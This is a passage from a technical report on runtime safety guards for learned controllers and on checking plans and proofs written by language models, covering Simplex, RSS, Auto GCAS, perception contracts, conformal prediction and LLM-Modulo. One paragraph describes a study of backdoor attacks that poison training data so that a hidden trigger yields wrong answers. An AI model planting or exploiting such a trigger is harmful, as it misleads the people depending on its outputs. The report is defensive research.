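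In this example, the inequality never requires more than full braking while h is zero or positive. Finding a function with this property is much harder for an aircraft, whose controls have limits and affect several motions at once. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead compute the margin during flight. Their guard, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and takes the smallest margin along the simulated path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is e^(−βh) for a chosen constant β, so it is close to zero far from a limit and reaches 100% at the limit.

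### Checking the fallback during operation

A good fallback may itself be too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check at every step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A second controller, which can also be unverified, plans a sequence that starts with this action and leads to a situation that stays safe, such as a car parked at the roadside.
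3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the system stores it and carries out its first action. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next action of the plan it stored earlier.

The system must start with a safe plan. It replaces that plan only with one that has passed the check, so it always has a safe plan to follow. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if it proposes only actions from which recovery is possible, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

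They tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The planner used neural networks developed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With a checker that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. A half-foot margin is enough in a simulation where the checker can predict the aircraft's motion from the same equations that move them. Real aircraft would need a larger margin to allow for errors in the model.

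| Method | What the developers must supply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and its recoverable states | The guard is simple and the proof is short | Switching is abrupt |
| Shield | A finite model of everything the environment can do | A program computes the guard, which interferes as little as the model permits | The computation grows quickly with the model |
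| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a margin function | Corrections are gradual | A valid margin function is hard to find when the controls have limits |
| Black-Box Simplex | An accurate, fast simulator and a safe initial plan | Nobody has to verify the fallback in advance | The checks need computing power during operation |

Simplex is the natural choice when the fallback is as simple as braking. Shields suit systems with a few distinct actions, such as opening and closing a valve, and barrier functions suit vehicles that must operate near their limits for long periods. Black-Box Simplex is useful when the best available fallback is itself a neural network.

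### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, other drivers control how the obstacles move. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a guard can check. The formulas express five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

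For the first rule, the minimum gap to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½pρ² + (v + pρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to p during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes.

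Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, p = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 23.9 metres. If the front car is stationary, the gap is 48.9 metres. This is more than the 43.3 metres calculated earlier because the rear car may be accelerating when the danger arises.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, like the one for Simplex. In heavy traffic, the guard calculates the acceleration limit that each nearby car imposes and applies the strictest, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of the cars' movements.

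The result depends heavily on B. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a gap of 23.9 metres is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 28 km/h. A very high B covers almost every front car, but the rear car must then treat each of them as if it were standing still, which would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters. Those parameters determine how much risk the public accepts, and a proof cannot establish how much is acceptable.

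RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on all sides and can't stop one of them from swerving into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) makes this limit explicit by comparing a reckless cut-in to a comet strike. Under the rules, the car is not responsible for either, though its passengers may still be hurt. The rules also don't account for comfort or fuel use, and the response they prescribe can be harsh.

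Changes in the environment can also put cars in an unsafe situation even when every car is following the RSS rules, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). For example, two cars may keep a correct gap on dry asphalt and then reach a patch of ice, where the same gap is far too short. A guard can allow for this by assuming poor grip everywhere, but the gaps then become too long for normal traffic.

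### Guards in service

The best-documented guard in use, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from their pilots' errors. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classes it as a Simplex design, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

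Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Typically, the pilot has lost consciousness in a tight turn. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over the same Nevada range about six months apart. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of these. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would soon get it too.

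Counting saves requires judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guard. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 recoveries to the software, while Lockheed Martin attributes one. A count of saves also leaves out missed failures and false alarms, so it can't give the guard's error rate.

Avoiding the ground is easier for a guard than avoiding other aircraft, because the ground doesn't move and maps of it exist. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a version that also prevents mid-air collisions and passed its flight tests in 2017. The fighters lacked a suitable data link to share their positions, an observation leak in the previous section's terms, so the laboratory could not put this version into service.

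Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break through limits on altitude, position and g-force. VISTA can also fly with an AI pilot, but these tests did not use one. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, and the team counts all 14 test points as successes. However, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the guard used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

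Waymo's robotaxis and the Mercedes-Benz CLA pair a learned driver with a separate safety layer. The CLA's layout resembles Simplex, since it runs a classical safety stack beside the learned one. For the induction proof to apply to such a car, the system would have to choose the learned trajectory only when the classical stack could still take over safely afterwards. Waymo's safety layer is partly learned, so no one can establish such a guarantee by reading it. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but this record covers the learned driver and the safety layer together. To estimate how many crashes the layer prevented, an analyst would also need to know how often it intervened and what the learned driver was about to do each time.

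### Overcautious guards

A guard can be safe and still intervene far too often. Miller and colleagues show this by changing one detail of their three-state example. From the middle state, the learned controller now returns to the start, while the fallback still leads to the crash. The learned controller could alternate between the start and the middle forever without harm, but the guard never lets it move to the middle, because the fallback can't recover from there. The guard is this cautious because its safety proof doesn't rely on the learned controller.

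Verification tools make the guard even more cautious because they overestimate danger, so the proven set R is smaller than the true one. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge R during operation. After an intervention, their system analyzes what the fallback would have done from the state that the guard blocked. If it can prove that the fallback would have been safe there, it adds the state to R, and the guard no longer blocks it. If the proof fails, the system searches for a short series of commands that leads back into R. The safety guarantee still holds because the system adds only states that it has proven safe.

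Miller and colleagues instead train a neural network to decide when to switch, with a large penalty for unsafe states. In simulation, the untrusted controller often stayed in control more than 50% longer than with conventional guards, and there were no safety violations. Their theorem guarantees safety if training finds the best possible switching policy, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The method also makes the guard opaque, so developers lose the main benefit of having a separate one.

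Much of an automated car's caution in traffic comes from assuming the worst about other drivers. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses real driving data to learn how much each road user contributes to avoiding a collision in a given scene. A barrier function then requires the automated car to do only its own share. The car drives less cautiously as a result, but it is safe only if the other road users do their share.

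The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with the problem by making the system act as late as possible. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots train close to the ground and to each other, so an earlier intervention would interfere with normal flying. How serious a false alarm is, and how to weigh it against a missed failure, depends on the failure rates calculated later.

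### Learners that depend on the guard

Developers often leave the guard on while the learned controller trains, so that the controller's mistakes don't cause damage. This can teach the controller to rely on the guard. Suppose a network proposes to accelerate towards a wall, the guard brakes instead, and the training program credits the good outcome to the network's proposal. Training then does nothing to discourage that proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues note that with this form of training, unsafe proposals are likely to be part of the best strategy the network can learn. Even penalizing them doesn't guarantee that they will disappear, so the guard has to stay on after training.

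Phan and colleagues measured the effect with an inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must keep upright. They trained networks with two learning algorithms. In one version, the guard replaced every proposal that might have made recovery impossible, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for such a proposal, and the fallback safely ended the attempt. They then ran each network from 1,000 starting positions, stopping a run at the first such proposal. With both algorithms, the networks trained on replacements failed in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps, while the networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000.

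The pendulum is a simple system, and success there doesn't guarantee success in a car. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to record the network's proposed actions as well as the system's actual ones. A car whose guard constantly corrects the network can have the same safety record as one whose guard never acts, until a sensor fault disables the guard. Phan and colleagues use the recorded proposals to train the network further. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. A simulator works out where each would have led, and the training program penalizes the dangerous ones before the network takes over again.

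## What a guard inherits from learned perception

The safety proofs in the previous section assume that the guard has correct readings of distance, speed and altitude. An aircraft can get its altitude from conventional instruments, but a car usually needs a neural network to find pedestrians. A guard that relies on the same network shares its errors.

### Guards with and without learned perception

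Bloomfield and Rushby divide the knowledge a guard needs into a domain model of how things behave, including braking distances and reaction times, and a local model of what is around the system right now. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and check it, but the local model is only as good as the sensors and software that build it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guard uses no machine learning and engineers can justify strong confidence in it. In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the guard depends on machine learning, typically to perceive its surroundings.

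A guard can reliably keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, or *geofence*. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, the guard compares it with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone strays. The boundary is a list of coordinates, so no perception system has to recognize it.

A car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which it has to get from a perception system. Engineers can verify the guard's braking formula, but "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model", as Bloomfield and Rushby write. They point out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of distance rules described earlier, typically takes its list of road users from the same perception system as the driving software. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, the rules never apply to them. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing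 the task, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own closed track.

Perception software can also fail by detecting an object without settling on what it is. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the braking rule from the previous section needs only about 2.2 seconds' notice at 20 m/s. But the classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the tracking software never determined where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. They add that newer methods are better, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

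### Adding a margin for distance errors

If the size of the perception error has a known limit, the guard can allow for it. In the previous section's example, a car at 20 m/s had to start braking 43.3 metres from the obstacle, provided that the distance reading was perfect. Suppose instead that the sensor may overstate the distance by up to 10%. When the obstacle is 43.3 metres away, the reading may be as high as

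1.1 × 43.3 = 47.7 metres,

so the guard must act at a reading of 47.7 metres. If it waited for a reading of 43.3, the obstacle could be only 39.4 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 25 km/h. The cost of the margin is that the car brakes 4.3 metres too early whenever the reading is exact.

No margin helps if the network misses the obstacle, because there is no reading to compare with the threshold. A margin doesn't help with late detection either. If the network first reports the obstacle at 30 metres, the guard brakes immediately whatever its threshold, and the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h. Engineers therefore need to know how often the network misses objects as well as how far off its readings can be.

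### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* states which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of acceptable outputs to every true state of the system. Let R be a set of safe states that the system must not leave, such as the recoverable states described earlier. The contract must meet two conditions:

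- *Conformance*: for every state x in R, and in all the environmental conditions the contract covers, the network's output is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: for every state x in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in R.

For the braking car, M could contain every reading between 90% and 110% of the true distance. The calculation with the 47.7-metre threshold is then the core of the correctness proof, and it doesn't involve the network. Conformance is a claim about the network, the camera and the weather. A missed obstacle or a reading 11% too high violates it. Miao and colleagues explain that researchers check conformance only against recorded data, because the perception software and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof.

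During operation the true state is unknown, so the system uses the contract to work out which states could have produced the output. Under the 10% contract, a reading of 47.7 metres means a true distance between 43.3 and 53 metres. Miao and colleagues pass the riskiest state in this range to the controller. They tested the method in simulation on cars that use a camera to follow other vehicles, in 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

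The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance. They had used another neural network to learn the range of possible states from data, and in these scenarios the range was wrong. Bad weather was one source of difficulty, and in one example the detector missed a vehicle completely. The correction adds a second opaque component, which engineers also have to test.

### Conformal prediction

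*Conformal prediction* is a way to get an error limit, such as the 10% above, from test data. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

1. Collect n images that played no part in training, each with a known true distance to an obstacle.
2. Give each image a score for how wrong the network is. Here the score is the reading divided by the true distance, or infinity if the network misses the obstacle.
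3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

The score s of a new image then satisfies

P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 images and an error rate of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 1.10, a new reading overstates the distance by at most 10% with a probability of at least 99%. If the network misses ten or more of the 999 obstacles, the 990th score is infinite and the method gives no usable limit.

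The proof assumes that the new image and the n test images are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1). The assumption holds for images drawn at random from the same conditions but not for images from a new city or the first snow of the winter, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those.

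Suppose a tenth of the test images show night scenes. The limit could hold for every daytime image but only 90% of the night images, and still hold for 99% overall. If the car then drives only at night, one reading in ten exceeds the limit, even though the network hasn't changed. Engineers can calculate separate limits for day and night, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that contracts could include limits that vary with the state of the system. Separate limits account only for differences that someone has thought of.

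Even 99% is low for a braking system. At ten readings a second, a 1% error rate means a bad reading every ten seconds on average. Most of these do no harm because the obstacle is still far away or the next reading is better, but errors in successive images of the same scene tend to be similar, so the next reading may also be wrong. A much lower error rate α requires far more data, because the formula gives a finite limit only if the number of labelled images, n, is at least 1/α − 1. An error rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 labelled images.

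When the network sorts images into categories, conformal prediction produces a set of categories that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield can then allow only the actions that are safe for every category in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines the two techniques for a simulated taxiing aircraft, whose network must distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. When the network is less certain, the set is larger and the shield allows fewer actions, so the aircraft needs a fallback in case the shield allows none.

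### Proofs about the perception network

To prove conformance instead of testing it, engineers would need a formula that specifies which pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Researchers therefore prove related properties that they can write down.

The most common guarantee for a perception network is robustness, which means that small changes to an image's pixels don't change the network's answer. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) argues that limits on pixel changes describe many real-world effects poorly. If a camera shifts slightly, almost every pixel may change, even though two or three numbers describe the shift. The paper models such geometric changes directly and calculates which states the system could reach as a result. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the more basic objection that a robust network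 can still be inaccurate, since it may miss the same pedestrian in every slightly altered version of an image.

Another approach replaces the camera with a learned model that generates an image for any state. Researchers can then verify the image generator, the perception network and the controller together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a taxiing aircraft and to a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a real image outside that range, such as one with glare that the generator cannot reproduce.

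Network size also limits verification, as the first section explained. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. These networks were small and took a few numbers as input, not images.

### What a taxiing aircraft needs from its network

The best-studied example of these problems is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses images from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested an early version in 30-second simulations against Boeing's requirement to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such tests can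 find failures but can't rule them out in situations that weren't simulated.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started from the other end. They took the requirement for the whole system and worked out what the network would have to do to meet it. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline or point more than 35 degrees away from it. The method has four steps:

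1. Model the controller and the aircraft as a machine with finitely many states. The simplest version divides position and heading into three bands each and has 99 states.
2. Check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. It was.
3. Let the network report any of the nine combinations of position and heading at any time, however wrong, and find every sequence of reports that leads to a violation.
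4. Remove those sequences, along with any that make a later violation unavoidable.

The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption* about the network. If the team compares the reports with the aircraft's true states, the system is safe with a given network exactly when that network meets the assumption. The team found this assumption without analyzing the network's 24 layers.

From this the researchers derived rules for single images. For example, when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline and points between 11.7 and 35 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. The rule for this case accepts the three of the nine possible reports that make the controller turn left. One is correct, another has the right heading but puts the aircraft in the middle band, and the third has the right position but gives the heading as straight ahead. The project's industry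 partner uses such rules to help write requirements for the network.

The assumption can also serve as a guard. The true position is unknown during operation, so the guard uses only the network's reports. For the 99-state system, it needs seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach without a violation. With 101 position bands, the system has 92,709 states and the guard has 301, and a laptop computed the guard in 82 seconds. In effect, the guard starts from a known position and works out each later one from the controller's commands. Its guarantee therefore holds only if the real aircraft moves as the model predicts, which a slippery taxiway could prevent.

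This guard keeps the modelled aircraft safe by stopping it when the reports become dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. With the guard, perception errors that would have taken the aircraft off the taxiway cause it to stop on the taxiway instead.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) measures how often the network TaxiNet makes errors on 11,108 images. TaxiNet put the aircraft in the correct one of five position bands in 62% of the images and in the correct one of three heading bands in 70%. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network reported "straight" for 4,748 and "left" for 2,139. The paper uses these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the moving aircraft,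 so when the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the network has a 30% chance of reporting "left".

The researchers also added a check for patterns in the network's internal activity that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after several failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was somewhat more accurate on these, with 66% of positions and 76% of headings correct. The model treats failures as independent, so the probability of three in a row is 0.6%. In fog, however, one failure is likely to be followed by others with the same cause.

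All these calculations assume that the images in operation resemble those in the data set. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that the data set itself mixed two very different conditions. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The team then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps. The table gives the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

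| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the correct figure for a bright day and just over half the correct figure for the dark. An airport that relied on it would either reject a system that works fairly well in good light or accept one that fails more than half the time in the dark.

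### Separate sensors and simpler models for the guard

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a guard that Collins Aerospace built so that a taxiing aircraft doesn't have to rely on its network for safety. The guard has three conventional position monitors. One uses GPS, one detects the centreline with traditional image processing, and one adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations. The system uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence and tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft stops less often. In a demonstration at four in the afternoon, the team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

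This works because a taxiway, like a geofence, has a fixed, mapped location. For cars, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes guards that use a much simpler model of the world than the driving system does. An emergency brake, for example, can use radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, so it doesn't need the classification that kept changing in the Uber crash. Bloomfield and Rushby consider strong assurance feasible for such a brake if it covers only a narrow situation, such as forward collisions on motorways. But because the brake doesn't identify objects, it also brakes hard for harmless ones, like the cardboard box in the first section.

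To make these stops rarer, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a third system between the driving network and the emergency brake. It has its own learned perception and surrounds every object with a safety zone, without identifying the object. If it detected the cardboard box from far away, it could change lanes before the emergency brake had to act. Nobody can prove that this middle system is reliable, but the safety argument requires only evidence that the emergency brake has to act less often. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system corrects most problems before an emergency shutdown is needed.

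Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to show that two perception systems make independent errors. They therefore reject multiplying the systems' miss rates to get a strong guarantee. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, that calculation implies that both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases. Some scenes are hard for any system, however different its sensors and training data, so the failure rate calculated later in the report has to allow for shared errors.

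A perception system can also check its detections against earlier ones. Most systems build a new list of objects from each set of sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend one that uses its existing model of the road to predict what the sensors will detect next. If a vehicle it has tracked for some time suddenly disappears, the prediction fails. The system can then account for the possibility that an undetected truck is hiding the vehicle, and slow down or change lanes as a precaution. This could catch some missed objects, but only when the miss contradicts a prediction.

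### Symbols that don't mean what their names say

The methods described so far compare the network's output with the truth, but a network can also be trained without that comparison. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using their rules for single images to train the network as well as to test it. Any report that leads to the right command would then count as correct. The network could learn to report "middle" for an aircraft on the right of the taxiway, an error that would be harmless with the original controller but might not be if the controller changed.

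Marra and colleagues call this kind of error a *reasoning shortcut*, because the network satisfies the rules while giving its symbols unintended meanings. In their driving example from the first section, the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights because training rewards only the correct decision to stop or go. The table compares the results in an ordinary car and in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross on red.

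| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correct | Goes, correct |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correct | Goes, wrong |
| Both | Red light | Stops, correct | Goes, wrong |
| Neither | Nothing | Goes, correct | Goes, correct |

We can count how many such mistakes the training data allow. The network can report a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. For each of the three scenes where the car must stop, any of three reports gives the right decision, and for the empty scene only "neither" does. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 ways to assign reports to scenes that make every decision correct, only one of which is intended. More examples of correct decisions would not narrow the choice, because all 27 assignments produce the same decisions.

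The count doesn't measure how often networks learn a wrong assignment, because training makes some assignments more likely than others. Marra and colleagues explain how the error arises but don't report how often it occurs. Developers who need a figure have to measure it for their own network by comparing its outputs with human labels for the lights and pedestrians in the same images.

A shortcut can disable a guard even in the ordinary car. Suppose a rule requires the car to pass pedestrians at walking pace. The network reports no pedestrians, so the rule never applies. The car's records are also misleading, because they show a stop at a red light that wasn't there. Marra and colleagues note that an explanation based on the symbols accurately describes the symbolic reasoning but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

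Training the network on a second task, decisions for emergency vehicles, removes some of the wrong assignments and leaves 4 of the 27. In all four, the network reports pedestrians correctly, but it may report a red light where there is none or miss one when a pedestrian is present. Adding labels for whether each image contains a red light leaves only the intended assignment. In a real system with hundreds of symbols, it is much harder to know which tasks and labels are enough.

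Marra and colleagues discuss several other remedies, each with limits:

- People can label every symbol in the training images. This addresses the problem most directly, but it is expensive, and someone has to choose the right set of symbols first.
- A pretrained model that links images and text can supply the labels. This saves work but may pass on that model's own misunderstandings.
- Developers can add rules about how the symbols relate to each other. Extra rules exclude some wrong meanings but don't necessarily leave only the right one.
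- People can rate the system's behaviour. This has the same weakness as training on decisions, because a car that stops for the wrong reason behaves correctly.
- Users can correct wrong symbols during operation, if they understand the symbols and have time to check them.

An attacker may also plant a wrong meaning on purpose. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tampered with training data so that a hidden trigger in an image would make the system give a wrong answer. The symbolic rules did not stop the networks from learning false concepts, but they limited the damage when the attacker's chosen answer contradicted the rules. In the driving example, reporting a pedestrian as a red light contradicts no rule, so the rules would not protect against a trigger that made the network do this.

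## Checking plans, proofs and programs written by language models

Plans, proofs and programs are texts in a formal language, so a conventional program can check every symbol and the guard doesn't need learned perception. Most of the remaining risk lies in the specification, which a language model often writes too.

### Generate and check

In *generate-and-check*, the loop from the first section, the model proposes an answer and the checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker is sound, every answer it accepts meets the specification, even if the model produced the answer at random.

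The model determines whether the system finds an answer at all. Suppose each proposal is right with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the checker accepts every right answer. The chance of getting an answer within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 15 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 79% if the model is right 10% of the time and 14% if it is right 1% of the time. A better model finds answers more often, but it doesn't make the accepted answers any more certain to meet the specification.

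This separation breaks down if the checker is unsound. If it accepts a wrong proposal with probability e, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

Suppose a checker accepts every correct proposal and 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are wrong is then about 5% for a model that is right half the time, 31% for one that is right 10% of the time, and 83% for one that is right 1% of the time. Approval from an unsound checker, such as a second language model, is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where most proposals are wrong.

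### Checking plans with LLM-Modulo

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take the morphine from the ward's cabinet to the operating theatre and leave the cabinet locked. A planning program describes the world as a set of facts, and describes each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts it adds and removes.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | Robot in ward, cabinet locked | Cabinet unlocked | Cabinet locked |
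| Take | Robot in ward, cabinet unlocked, morphine in cabinet | Robot holds morphine | Morphine in cabinet |
| Lock | Robot in ward, cabinet unlocked | Cabinet locked | Cabinet unlocked |
| Go | Robot in ward | Robot in theatre | Robot in ward |
| Deliver | Robot in theatre, robot holds morphine | Morphine in theatre | Robot holds morphine |

Action a changes the current set of facts s to (s − removed facts) ∪ added facts. A plan is valid if the facts each action requires are true just before that action and the goal holds at the end.

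Suppose a language model proposes *unlock, take, go, lock, deliver*. The checker works through the list and rejects the fourth action because the robot is no longer in the ward. The model then proposes *unlock, take, lock, go, deliver*, which the checker accepts. The check takes five steps, whereas finding a plan in a large domain can require searching through millions of sequences.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) develops this loop into a general design called LLM-Modulo. Several checkers, called *critics*, examine each plan. Hard critics check correctness, such as action order, timing and resource use. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and can be language models themselves. The system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it, so its soundness depends entirely on the hard critics. The critics'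 feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair, and a controller combines it into the next prompt.

People contribute outside this loop. An expert helps write the description of the actions once for each domain, and the user clarifies each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues don't want people to prompt the model repeatedly, because this takes too much time and because someone who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the model towards it.

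They report an 82% success rate on Blocks World, a standard test in which a robot arm stacks blocks, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a widely used plan checker. The rate was 70% in a logistics domain and only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, which make no difference to a conventional planner. Even there, every plan the system returned was valid, since VAL had checked it.

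The claim in the paper's title applies to the models of early 2024. Without feedback, none of the six models tested in the paper solved more than 60% of the Blocks World problems. Later models plan much better, but the argument for a separate checker doesn't depend on how well the model plans. Kambhampati and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a critic of its own answers to graph-colouring problems, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 did worse when it critiqued its own answers, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

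Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner can be far more efficient on problems that it can solve. They argue for LLM-Modulo because some problems can't be expressed in a planner's language. For example, a trip may have to stay within a budget and also include varied attractions, and separate critics can check each requirement. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics raised the success rate to about 4%, so the system still usually had no plan to return.

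*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from finished answers to the reasoning that leads to them. While a model works, a copy of it reads the unfinished reasoning and extracts the facts that the checkers need, such as the moves made so far in a maze. If a checker finds a violation, the system discards the later text and resumes with the checker's feedback. After five failed corrections, it returns no solution. In one customer-service test, this raised a small model's task completion from 32% to 87%. However, the guarantee holds only if the extracted facts are right, and a language model usually extracts them, so even a sound checker can approve a path through a wall if it receives the wrong move.

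### Translating a request into a formal problem

In another design, the language model only translates the request, and a conventional planner finds the plan. The usual formal language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file describes the domain, including its possible actions, and another describes the particular problem. The robot's task goes through four steps:

1. The nurse states the request in ordinary language.
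2. The language model writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The correct goal is `(and (in-theatre morphine) (locked cabinet))`.
3. The planner finds the shortest plan, *unlock, take, lock, go, deliver*, and VAL confirms that it is valid.
4. The robot carries out the plan.

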